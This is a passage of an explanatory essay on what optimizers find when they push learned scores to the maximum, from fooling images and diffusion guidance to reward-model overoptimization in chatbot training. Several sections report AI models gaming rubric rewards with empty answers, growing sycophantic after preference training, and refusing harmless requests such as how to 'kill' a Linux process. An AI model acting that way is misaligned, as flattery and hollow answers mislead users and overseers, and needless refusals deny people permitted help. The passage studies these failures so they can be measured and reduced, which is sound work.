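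The picture is evidence about one generator, but the reasoning from probability is weaker than it looks. As another commenter noted, the density of a latent isn't the density of the image it produces. If a generator g turns one number z into one brightness x, and always increases with z, the densities are related by

$$p_{image}(x)=\frac{p_{latent}(z)}{g'(z)}$$

Suppose a latent z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, produces an image with brightness g(z) = Φ(2z), where Φ(y) is the share of a standard normal distribution below y. At z = 0, the brightness is 0.5 and its probability density is 0.5. At z = 1, the brightness is 0.977 and its density is 2.24. The most probable latent, z = 0, therefore produces the brightness with the lowest density.

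The most probable case also doesn't have to be an ordinary one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but we would practically never see it because so many sequences have about 60 heads. A third commenter said that, similarly, the most probable essay would be a single word or, after a correction for length, one word repeated.

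That commenter mainly objected that someone who wants a very good essay looks for the highest-quality one, not the most probable one. By the same reasoning, the most face-like image is the one with the highest face score. This seems the right reading for an optimizer, but it doesn't show what the image looks like. Another participant expected it to be at least as inhuman as the dreamlike pictures made by amplifying a classifier's responses, but admitted to not having tried it.

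Others replied that nobody makes faces that way. Modern image generators combine a model of ordinary images with guidance toward the description, and they produce good faces. One opponent argued that this method lowers quality whenever the best result would be an unusual one. Someone else doubted that any agent decides by maximizing the activation of its own concepts. People don't choose as a friend whatever most strongly triggers their sense of having found one. These are fair points about how systems work, but they don't answer Soares's question about the maximum.

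### Climbing a classifier's score

*Gradient ascent* is the simplest way to look for that maximum. A program calculates how the score s would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats:

$$x_{new}=x+\eta\,\nabla s(x)$$

The number η sets the size of each step. The search stops when the score is high enough or no small change improves it, so the search may miss other images with higher scores.

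In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran this test on AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They started near the average training image and adjusted it to raise the target class's probability until it reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable. Adding a penalty on extreme pixel values made them more recognizable and slightly lowered the probabilities.

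Most of their experiments used a slower search modeled on evolution. The program kept the best image so far for each class, made random changes to copies, and replaced an image whenever a copy scored higher. With a classifier of handwritten digits, images resembling television static reached a probability of 99.99% within 50 rounds. The search worked less well on AlexNet. After 20,000 rounds the median probability was 21.59%, although the static for 45 classes reached at least 99%.

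The researchers then built images out of regular patterns instead of separate pixels, hoping to make the results more recognizable. People had already bred recognizable pictures from such patterns on a website by choosing the ones they liked. When the researchers used AlexNet's class probabilities to choose the images instead, the median probability was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, similar to that for real photographs, but few of the images looked like their class.

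The patterns contained features of their categories. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, the "starfish" had orange against blue, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the probability a little. The repetition exaggerates what separates baseballs from other things, as a caricature would. But people wouldn't call the result a baseball, so it is a non-instance, like the red rod that gull chicks pecked.

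According to Nguyen and colleagues, this happens because a classifier estimates the probability of the class given the image, but not how probable the image itself is. The class probability can keep rising far from any real example, as it did for the friendly replies. A model that also estimated the image's probability could discount high class probabilities for images unlike anything in the world, but the researchers had no such model good enough to test on photographs.

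They also added the bad images to the contrast category by retraining the digit classifier with an eleventh class, "fooling images". They then evolved new images against the retrained classifier, added those to the class, and repeated the process. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and new ones still reached 99.99% confidence. With AlexNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the breeding website in the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the drawing style, so images evolved in another style might still have fooled it.

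An ensemble of three differently built networks helped only partly. Evolution still found images that the networks gave an average probability of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

These results are more than ten years old and don't show how accurate current classifiers are. But they refute the idea that a program that recognizes ordinary photographs well must give its highest scores to good examples. Hibbard's answer depended on that idea, although he had in mind a machine better than people at recognizing expressions, and AlexNet was far less capable than that.

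The University of Wyoming Art Museum accepted some of the images for a selective competition and displayed them. Its judges apparently saw them as examples of art, regardless of how well they represented starfish.

### Classifiers that resist small changes

Some classifiers have more recognizable maxima. In ordinary training, engineers adjust a network to reduce its average error L on the training images. In *robust training* they reduce its error on the worst version of each image that a small change δ can produce:

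$$\min_{\text{network}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct class, and ε is the largest change allowed. If a faint pattern of dots could make the network label a dog as a cat, the network has to stop relying on those dots.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used gradient ascent on networks trained this way. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of its photographs and drew a blurry starting image from it. They then raised the class score while keeping the image within a set distance of the starting image. The results looked like dogs, birds and buildings.

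These searches started from something with the colors and layout of the class and could change it only by a limited amount, which gave them two advantages over the search that fooled AlexNet. The limit was 3 units in training and 40 when generating images. The researchers also ran a longer search, with a limit of 300 units, that started from photographs of other classes. Those pictures also resembled the target class, so the robust training probably explains much of the resemblance.

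The pictures did better than those from BigGAN, then a leading generator, on one of the usual quality measures and worse on the other. The *Inception Score* is higher when another classifier assigns each image confidently to a class and the whole set covers many classes. The pictures scored 259, BigGAN 233 and real photographs 332. The *Fréchet Inception Distance* compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4.

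Santurkar and colleagues explain the gap by calling their samples "essentially adversarial examples", meaning images optimized against a classifier, which other classifiers also tend to label with high confidence. Mild caricatures would also combine high confidence with a greater distance from real photographs, because they would look more clearly like dogs than most dogs do but less like photographs of dogs. Odd textures or colors would raise the distance too, so we can't tell from the two numbers whether the pictures are caricatures. It is safest to describe them as recognizable members of their category that may be exaggerated.

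Even a robust score can depend on the wrong feature. One version of the horse-and-zebra classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky, so pushing a zebra toward "horse" didn't turn it into a plausible horse. If the horses in the training photographs appeared under blue skies more often than the zebras did, the sky helped to tell them apart. Training with small changes to the pixels doesn't remove such a clue, because adding or removing a blue sky is a large change.

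### Ascent on image-text models

More recent work optimizes images to score highly on models that compare images with text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores the match by how closely the lists point in the same direction. An optimizer can therefore try to maximize an image's match with "a face" or any other phrase, not just the classes on a fixed list.

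Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, found that plain gradient ascent on the pixels still gives noise-like patterns. They then wrote the image as a sum of layers with different resolutions, from one block of color covering the whole picture up to a layer of 224 × 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers at once:

$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

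P_r is the layer with r × r pixels, and the tanh function keeps each brightness between 0 and 1. The program also shifted the image at random and added noise at every step, so the match had to hold despite both. After 100 steps, the results were recognizable volcanoes, city scenes and flags.

The layers change which images the search reaches first, but they don't rule any out, because the finest layer could produce all the noise by itself. If making the whole picture bluer raises the score slightly at every pixel, the coarsest layer adds up that advantage over all 50,176 pixels and changes a lot. A speck of noise covers too few pixels to build up the same advantage. The paper's comparison pictures fit this account, since random shifts, noise and several CLIP models together gave only the beginnings of structure, and adding the layers made the images coherent.

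The 2025 result should change our expectations about what a search will find more than about which image scores highest. Fort and Whitaker say the images that match a caption include both natural pictures and noise, and their method usually finds a natural one. They don't claim that the natural ones score higher. A search with fewer restrictions, or a much longer one, could still end in noise.

CLIP's score also favors a kind of non-instance that AlexNet's results didn't include. Without a correction, the method tends to write the caption into the picture, since a picture of the word "volcano" matches "volcano" very well without showing one. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted 0.3 or 0.6 times the image's match with "Optical Character Recognition". They also subtracted 0.3 times its match with "multiple exposure" to avoid superimposed images. In effect, they added contrast categories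 by hand after seeing what went wrong.

The evidence is mainly pictures that the researchers chose and described themselves. They call the flags "far from perfect", report that quality varies between runs and prompts, and found that some CLIP models worked particularly badly for no obvious reason. The volcanoes are recognizable, but people haven't rated them for typicality, so we can't say whether they are closer to prototypes or to caricatures.

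### Guidance in diffusion models

A *diffusion model* makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step it moves the image toward versions that would be more probable at that level of noise. To get an image of a particular category c, engineers usually add *guidance*, which strengthens whatever separates the category from images in general. If w is the strength, each step follows

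$$(1+w)\,\nabla\ln p(x\mid c)-w\,\nabla\ln p(x)$$

where both probabilities are for images at the current level of noise. The intention is to sample images in proportion to

$$p(x)\;p(c\mid x)^{1+w}$$

With w = −1 the category has no influence, and with w = 0 the model produces ordinary members of it. (Some writers call the whole exponent w, so their w = 1 is w = 0 here.) As w grows, the model produces more of the images that a classifier would label with greater certainty. Plain gradient ascent lacks the factor p(x), which should keep static and repeated stitching improbable.

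*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that guidance doesn't sample from this target. The formula for the steps is correct for finished images, but the model applies it to noisy ones, which isn't equivalent to adding noise to the target.

One of their two main cases happens to be the same as the friendly and curt replies from earlier, two equally common groups with means of 1 and −1 and a spread of 1. Let a be the proportion of the original signal at each stage, rising from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished reply. In their version, which adds no fresh noise along the way, the guided steps reduce to

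$$\frac{dx}{da}=1+2w\,P(\text{curt}\mid x\text{ at stage }a)$$

Without guidance, every starting value moves up by exactly 1, which turns noise centered on 0 into friendly replies centered on 1. Guidance adds a push that depends on how likely the noisy reply is to be curt. Early on, all replies look alike and that probability is about a half, so the push is strong, and no later step undoes it. The target distribution depends only on the probability that the finished reply is friendly, which is already close to 1 a little way out.

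Solving the equation numerically gives these median replies:

| Strength w | Median of the intended target | Median of the guided replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 3.72 |

At w = 3, the median guided reply is warmer than about nine in ten ordinary friendly replies, which is still within the ordinary range. At w = 10, it is warmer than all but one in 300, which makes it a caricature. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, for large w, nearly all guided results lie beyond √w, while the middle of the target moves outward only about as fast as the logarithm of w.

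Guidance also reduces variety. The middle two thirds of the replies lie between 0 and 2 without guidance, and between 1.76 and 2.94 with guidance at w = 3. Earlier work that the researchers cite had proved that, for mixtures of normal distributions, guidance never lowers the probability of the label and never increases variety.

In the paper's other case, the categories don't overlap. Suppose all friendly replies lie between 1 and 3 and all curt ones between −3 and −1. Every friendly reply is friendly with probability 1, so raising that probability to a power changes nothing, and the target stays the same for every w above −1. Yet the guided replies cluster toward 3, the end furthest from the curt ones. The paper calls such results "archetypes". They are real members of the category, but they lie at its edge, and the score gives no reason to prefer them.

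This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted, but the cause is different. In edge instantiation, the highest-scoring option is an extreme one, whereas here all the friendly replies tie for the highest score and the procedure chooses among them.

Guidance can also push results outside the category altogether. When w is large, the path goes past the edge, through a region where the model had few training examples, before coming back. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that in some cases a large enough w puts almost every result outside the data, however small the model's average error. The proof places the error where it does the most harm, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

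The researchers looked for the same pattern in images of handwritten zeros, measuring progress along the line from the average of the other digits to the average zero. At high strengths, the path went too far and came back, as in the theory. They judged the images best at w = 3, the highest strength they tried at which the path didn't turn back.

The pattern didn't appear in pictures of tigers from a model trained on photographs, even with an exponent of 25. That model's categories overlap, unlike those in the theory, and the images kept moving in the tiger direction. Some color values went outside the range from 0 to 255 that a screen can show. The program cut them off at the limits, which leaves areas of pure, full-strength color and may partly explain why strongly guided images look oversaturated. The best-looking tigers came from an exponent of 5, the highest setting at which no values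 had to be cut. The researchers present this as a minimal demonstration, and they had no viewers rate the tigers.

The theory covers only one-dimensional categories and diffusion that adds no new noise at each step. A paper by Bradley and Nakkiran from the same year found that guidance behaves differently when the model does add new noise at each step. The table above is therefore not a forecast for any particular image generator.

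One participant in the face dispute proposed a harder test, which is to train a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then use a classifier to guide it toward faces. The participant predicted that good faces would be very difficult or impossible to get, and that most would look nightmarish. This is plausible, since p(x) would be tiny for every face, and guidance would have to push the model toward images it is very unlikely to generate, instead of selecting among images it can already generate. Good faces from such a model would be much stronger evidence about the classifier than good faces from a model trained on millions of them.

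### An experiment on faces

An experimenter could test the dispute about faces more directly by taking one face classifier and adjusting images to raise its score, starting from many points such as static, landscapes and ordinary portraits. They would record the final score of each image, along with scores for samples from a generator, the face from its all-zero latent, and images made at several guidance strengths. If a recognizable face scores lower than a patch of static, the search that found the face stopped short of the maximum.

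Viewers should say what each image shows before they learn that the study is about faces. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that some of their evolved pictures became recognizable once people knew the intended class, and a viewer looking for a face can see one in a power socket. After describing the images, viewers could answer the questions about membership and typicality separately.

Testing the image on a second, separately trained classifier would show whether its high score reflects errors peculiar to one network, but not whether the image is a face. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to score highly on either AlexNet or GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, and the other network gave the same label to about a fifth of them.

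To tell a caricature from an unusual but undistorted face, the experimenter would measure the positions of the features, as Anderson and Livingstone did with their celebrities, and check whether the distances lie outside the range of real faces. Finally, the experimenter would retrain the classifier with different non-faces. If replacing landscapes with animal heads makes the faciest face less like an animal's, that is good evidence that the face is a caricature.

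## How to read the results of optimizing a learned reward

People can look at an optimized image and say whether it shows a face. Chatbots are harder to check because they write far more replies than anyone could read. Engineers therefore monitor training mainly by tracking the reward being optimized, a separate measure of quality, and the KL divergence from the reference distribution. They can tell from these numbers that quality has started to fall, but they have to read some of the replies to learn whether they have become caricatures, non-instances or merely dull.

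### What a comparison leaves out

Statisticians call the formula shown earlier, which links rewards to pairwise preferences, the *Bradley–Terry model*. As *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) explains, it assumes that every reply has a hidden quality score and that judges' choices depend on these scores, with some randomness. Rearranged, the formula makes the difference in reward the logarithm of the odds, where P is the share of judges who prefer reply a to reply b:

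$$r_a-r_b=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If three judges in four prefer a to b, the odds are 3 to 1 and a scores 1.1 points above b. If b beats a third reply, c, by the same margin, the model scores a above c by 2.2 points. It then predicts that nine judges in ten would choose a over c, even if nobody has compared them.

We can't tell from a preference for reply a over reply b whether a is friendly enough, too friendly, or friendly at all. If every judge prefers a, the observed odds of choosing it are infinite, and the fitted difference in reward between a and b keeps growing for as long as the engineers train the reward model. We can learn from the judges where friendliness becomes excessive only if they see replies that are too friendly, such as the gushing ones, and choose milder ones.

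The Bradley–Terry model also measures the strength of a preference by how much judges agree, so a slight preference that everyone shares produces a larger difference in reward than a strong one that divides them. Training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences, but it can still match them poorly, because preferences may not fit on one scale. For example, if two thirds of judges prefer a warm reply to an accurate one, two thirds prefer the accurate one to a short one, and two thirds prefer the short one to the warm one, the closest model gives all three the same reward.

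Comparisons don't record the judges' reasons either, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out. Suppose the shop's most helpful replies happen to contain hearts. Judges who care only about helpfulness will still choose the replies with hearts, and the reward model may learn to reward hearts. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that optimization can amplify traits that merely accompany quality. Its experiments used models deliberately trained to combine such a trait with better answers, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

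### Scores that rise and then fall

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Paying people to judge enough replies would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. This *gold* model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized replies for a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

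They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes n replies and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In *reinforcement learning*, a program repeatedly adjusts the language model itself so that high-scoring replies become more probable. For best-of-n, there is an exact formula for the KL divergence:

$$KL=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The researchers found that the average gold score R depended in a regular way on d, the square root of the KL divergence:

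$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{RL}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

Here a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both have to be fitted separately for each method and proxy. An R of 0 means replies are as good, on average, as before optimization.

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are made-up values, best-of-n gives:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Replies to choose from | Gold score |
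|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2. At d = 4, the program has rejected about 24 million replies to find one that is no better, on average, than a reply taken at random. In general, the gold score with this method peaks at d = a/2b, and the gain falls to zero at a/b, twice as far out. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero about 2.7 times as far out. The reinforcement learning formula for the gold score can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

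The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores held up better. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same d can mean much less optimization with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n.

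Random errors alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score still rises. The researchers think it falls because optimization produces replies unlike those the proxy was trained on, and the proxy's errors on these replies are no longer random. Their example is a proxy that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better and keeps rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

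Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Many engineers now use *rubrics*, lists of criteria that another language model checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the same rise and fall with rubric scores, on tasks not used in training.

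The newest formula levels off instead of falling. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a gold model with 70 billion parameters labels the data, and the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes a level set by ln M, more optimization brings no further gain. More data helps very slowly, because doubling the limit means raising M to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The paper also notes that performance can get worse past some budget, which this formula doesn't describe.

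These curves don't show what has gone wrong with the replies. If the shop's gold score falls from 1.0 to 0.2, the curve looks the same whether its chatbot is sending rows of hearts, sending everyone the same dull sentence, or repeating the word "friend". A gold model can also share its proxy's mistakes, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

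### Exaggeration

Length is the easiest exaggeration to measure. A longer answer often contains more of what the reader needs, so length is a reasonable sign of quality among ordinary answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical advice, found that preferred answers were systematically longer than rejected ones, and that preference was negatively associated with the qualities most important for patients' safety. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention having seen optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

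Length doesn't fully explain the fall, though. In the 2024 work on direct training, smaller models relied more on length, but correcting for it changed the curve without removing the fall, and may have made the fall worse.

Rubrics can encourage padding in a different way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts 12,956 rubric items by what the judge has to check. About 90% reward an answer for containing something, and under 9% reward it for being true or for avoiding something. During training, the share of "contains" items that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and avoidance items satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers gained more of the visible features of a good answer without becoming more reliable. This is close to the definition of a caricature, although some of the added material was presumably useful.

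Flattery, or *sycophancy*, exaggerates agreeableness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces it to comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If judges tend to prefer the agreeing reply, the learned reward tends to score it higher, and optimization magnifies the difference. A common training method multiplies each reply's probability under the reference distribution by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that distribution, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

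Suppose judges prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41, and a fifth of the model's replies agree with the user's mistake before training. Training raises that share to 27% with β = 1 and to 94% with β = 0.1. At the lower β, the model would almost always agree with the mistake, even though the judges were only slightly biased and many of them chose the correction.

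The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering. Researchers can look for such a tilt before training by comparing the rewards of replies that differ in one trait. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) defines the strength of a bias toward a trait A as the average difference:

$$\text{bias}(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{reply with }A)-R(\text{same reply without }A)\big]$$

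*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five leading reward models and still found biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence. How often a chatbot flatters also depends on how hard the engineers optimize and what else they train it on, so it can't be inferred from the reward model's bias alone.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows one exaggeration from the reward to the finished product. After the company launched GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which the system's instructions described as playful. This personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as the rest.

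Engineers had used a separate reward to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, this reward tended to favor outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other outputs for the same task. Mentions of goblins also increased in replies without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in replies with them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because engineers reused model-written text as training data. GPT-5.5 had the habit too, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

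A single goblin metaphor is ordinary playful writing. The model's writing became a caricature because it used them so often, which a judge comparing two replies at a time would have had trouble noticing. The case also fits the problem of missing reasons, since the reward was meant to encourage playfulness but favored a word that accompanied it. The published percentages are relative, so they don't show what share of all replies contained a goblin.

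Caution can also be exaggerated. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, Lambert recalls chatbots from 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. Lambert attributes their caution to the companies' guidelines, system instructions and choice of data, as well as the optimizer. These refusals have since become less prominent.

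### Blandness

Optimization can also make replies too ordinary. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a chatbot that was asked for a joke about coffee five times and gave the same one each time, about a coffee that got mugged. Each reply would be an ordinary good case on its own, and the dullness appears only when we look at several together. Similarly, people rated three robins a poorer sample of birds than a robin, an eagle and a seagull.

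The researchers trace part of this to *typicality bias*, a tendency of judges to prefer familiar text. By typicality they mean how probable a text is according to a *base model*, which has learned to predict ordinary writing and hasn't yet been trained on preferences. That is different from asking people how good an example something is, though the two may often agree. They write the reward as

$$r=r_{\text{true}}+\alpha\ln\pi_{ref}+\text{noise}$$

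where π_ref is the text's probability under the base model and α is the strength of the bias.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a collection of replies that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the reply that was more probable under a base model had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model. A reply one standard deviation less typical than the other reply had about a 41% chance of being rated more helpful, compared with about 59% for a reply one standard deviation more typical.

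That is a moderate bias, and the evidence for it is fairly good. The main weakness is that equally correct replies can differ in quality. A clearly written reply is probably easier for a base model to predict and is also more helpful, so some of the effect may be a justified preference for clear writing.

A second test is less convincing. Five smaller base models gave the preferred reply the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, across models and datasets. These pairs weren't matched for correctness. Each percentage is based on 2,500 pairs and has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the lowest could be due to chance.

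A moderate bias can still have a large effect after optimization. If several replies have the same true value, the trained model's probabilities become proportional to

$$\pi_{ref}^{\,\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a base model knows five equally good jokes and tells them 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time. The most common joke's share rises to 78% with γ = 3 and to 97% with γ = 6. We can't put the measured α directly into this formula, because the researchers measured it on the average probability per word fragment and the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, but the direction of the effect should be the same.

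The trained model still seems able to produce the other jokes. When the researchers asked it for five jokes with a probability for each, it gave different ones. In creative writing, this kind of request made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

Typicality bias pulls toward the middle, while the preference for warmth or length pulls outward, so the same judges can produce either result. In the running example, the reward for friendliness was 2x, which has no maximum. If the judges also like typical friendly replies, and α is the strength of that liking, the reward becomes

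$$2x-\frac{\alpha\,(x-1)^2}{2}$$

apart from a constant, and it peaks at x = 1 + 2/α. With α = 0.5 the best reply is at 5, where the one with the hearts was. With α = 2 it is at 2, which is well within the ordinary range. A designer who removed typicality bias to get livelier replies might therefore get more exaggerated ones.

Not all recent measurements of sameness measure blandness. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to pick among options with equal probability returned the same option in more than 94% of attempts. For some options, the gap between the model's scores was over 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one. But few users ask a chatbot to pick at random.

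*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that, after preference training, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test. Giving the same answer every time may be right for a factual question. Repetition is harder to excuse in fiction, which is the paper's subject. For example, Google's Gemma models keep naming characters Elara, and other models often use Elias.

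These names also show that a repeated choice needn't be typical, since few people are called Elara. Typicality bias isn't always the cause of repetition, either. Other researchers traced stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the training data of one open model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite problem, in which some combinations of model and dataset give outputs more diverse than the human writing they are meant to match. So a figure for one model and one task is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

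### High scores for wrong or empty answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton printed some of the answers that won their best-of-n searches. One prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? These are some of the winners, shortened, when a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among different numbers of answers:

| Answers to choose from | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
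| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole, drilled to look for fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, which lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search found the right answer among the first ten and then replaced it. The tornado answer is a grammatical English reply about something else, and few people would accept it as a solution to the riddle. It falls outside the category "right answer", and it doesn't look like an exaggerated version of a good answer either.

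The gold model made a mistake here too by scoring the pothole above the sponge. The gold score on this riddle fell and then recovered without the answers getting any better. As the researchers point out, one riddle is weak evidence about the average, and the proxy was tiny even for 2022. But the example shows why the winning answers are worth reading along with the curve.

More recent judges read much better, and they make different mistakes. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score on a criterion to empty assurances or generic safety advice, although the required content is missing. In one test, the credit sometimes remained after the researchers deleted the passage that was supposed to have earned it. Training raises the probability of answers that score above their group's average, so undeserved credit can determine whether training encourages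 or discourages an answer.

Suppose one of the shop's criteria is "explains how to get a refund". A reply saying that the shop takes refunds seriously and is committed to a smooth process could pass. It may be a good example of a polite reply, but it doesn't explain how to get a refund. Whether it is a non-instance depends on which category the score was meant to measure.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) suggests why training might favor such replies. In an ordinary rubric, each criterion adds a fixed amount to the score, however hard it is to satisfy. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may add no more than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to produce. The researchers altered a model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the rewards changed. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward considerably, but mentioning only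 the general topic did not raise it at all. Recommending a risky and unnecessary test did not lower the reward, because no criterion penalized it.

These experiments show that rubrics can reward empty answers. They tested judges and training rewards, so they don't measure how often a current chatbot gives empty replies. We expect outright gibberish to be rarer, since modern judges can recognize it easily, but this is a guess.

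### Errors among the highest scores

A reward model can be right about nearly all replies and still be a poor target for an optimizer. Suppose one ranks replies perfectly, except that it puts the worst 1% at the top. On random pairs of replies, it picks the better one about 98% of the time, because it can only make a mistake when a pair includes a reply from that 1%. The next table shows the results of using its scores to choose the best of n replies. True quality is the percentage of ordinary replies that the chosen reply actually beats, on average.

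| Replies to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that one of the worst 1% wins | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 10% | 82% |
| 50 | 2.9 | 39% | 60% |
| 500 | 5.2 | 99% | 1% |

The reward model is very useful for choosing among ten replies, but a set of 500 will almost certainly include one of the misjudged replies, and the optimizer will choose it. The same error at the bottom of the ranking would hardly matter, because the optimizer almost never chooses from there.

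Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, proved a version of this for reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence. They assumed that the reward model produces the right set of scores but may assign them to the wrong replies. In their calculations, the damage depends mostly on mistakes among the best replies, and these mistakes may not show until optimization gets stronger. A reward model that ranks only the top 10% correctly, and gets the rest wrong, soon does almost as well as a perfect one.

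They then measured the accuracy of rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written after seeing only the prompts. The rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own direct judgment on 66.2% of answer pairs from a weaker model, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. They improved the rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 two excellent answers, asking what distinguished them, and adding the difference as a new criterion. After several rounds, agreement on the stronger model's answers rose to between 48% and 49%.

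On medical questions, the model trained on the improved rubrics beat a fixed rival in 34.4% of comparisons, up from 21.7% with the original rubrics. Its quality also began to decline much later in training, whereas with the original rubrics quality peaked early and then fell quickly. This fits the theory, although the evidence comes from one family of small models. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so a criterion that matched its biases as a judge would have looked like an improvement.

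The 40.3% figure also looks worse than it is, because the researchers counted ties as mistakes. Two excellent answers can easily satisfy the same criteria and get the same score. A tie doesn't push the optimizer toward exaggeration, but a rubric that scores the worse answer higher does push it in the wrong direction. A designer would need to count ties and reversed rankings separately to know how dangerous the errors among the best answers are.

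## How to choose the score, the contrast examples and the stopping point

Better rubrics reduce the errors among the highest-scoring outputs, but some errors always remain. How much harm they do depends on the scale of the score, the bad examples used to train it, and when the optimizer stops. The shop can choose all three and check its choices by reading the replies.

### The scale of the score

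When engineers train a chatbot to raise a reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference distribution. If s(x) is the score of reply x, Q the reference distribution and P the new one, they try to maximize

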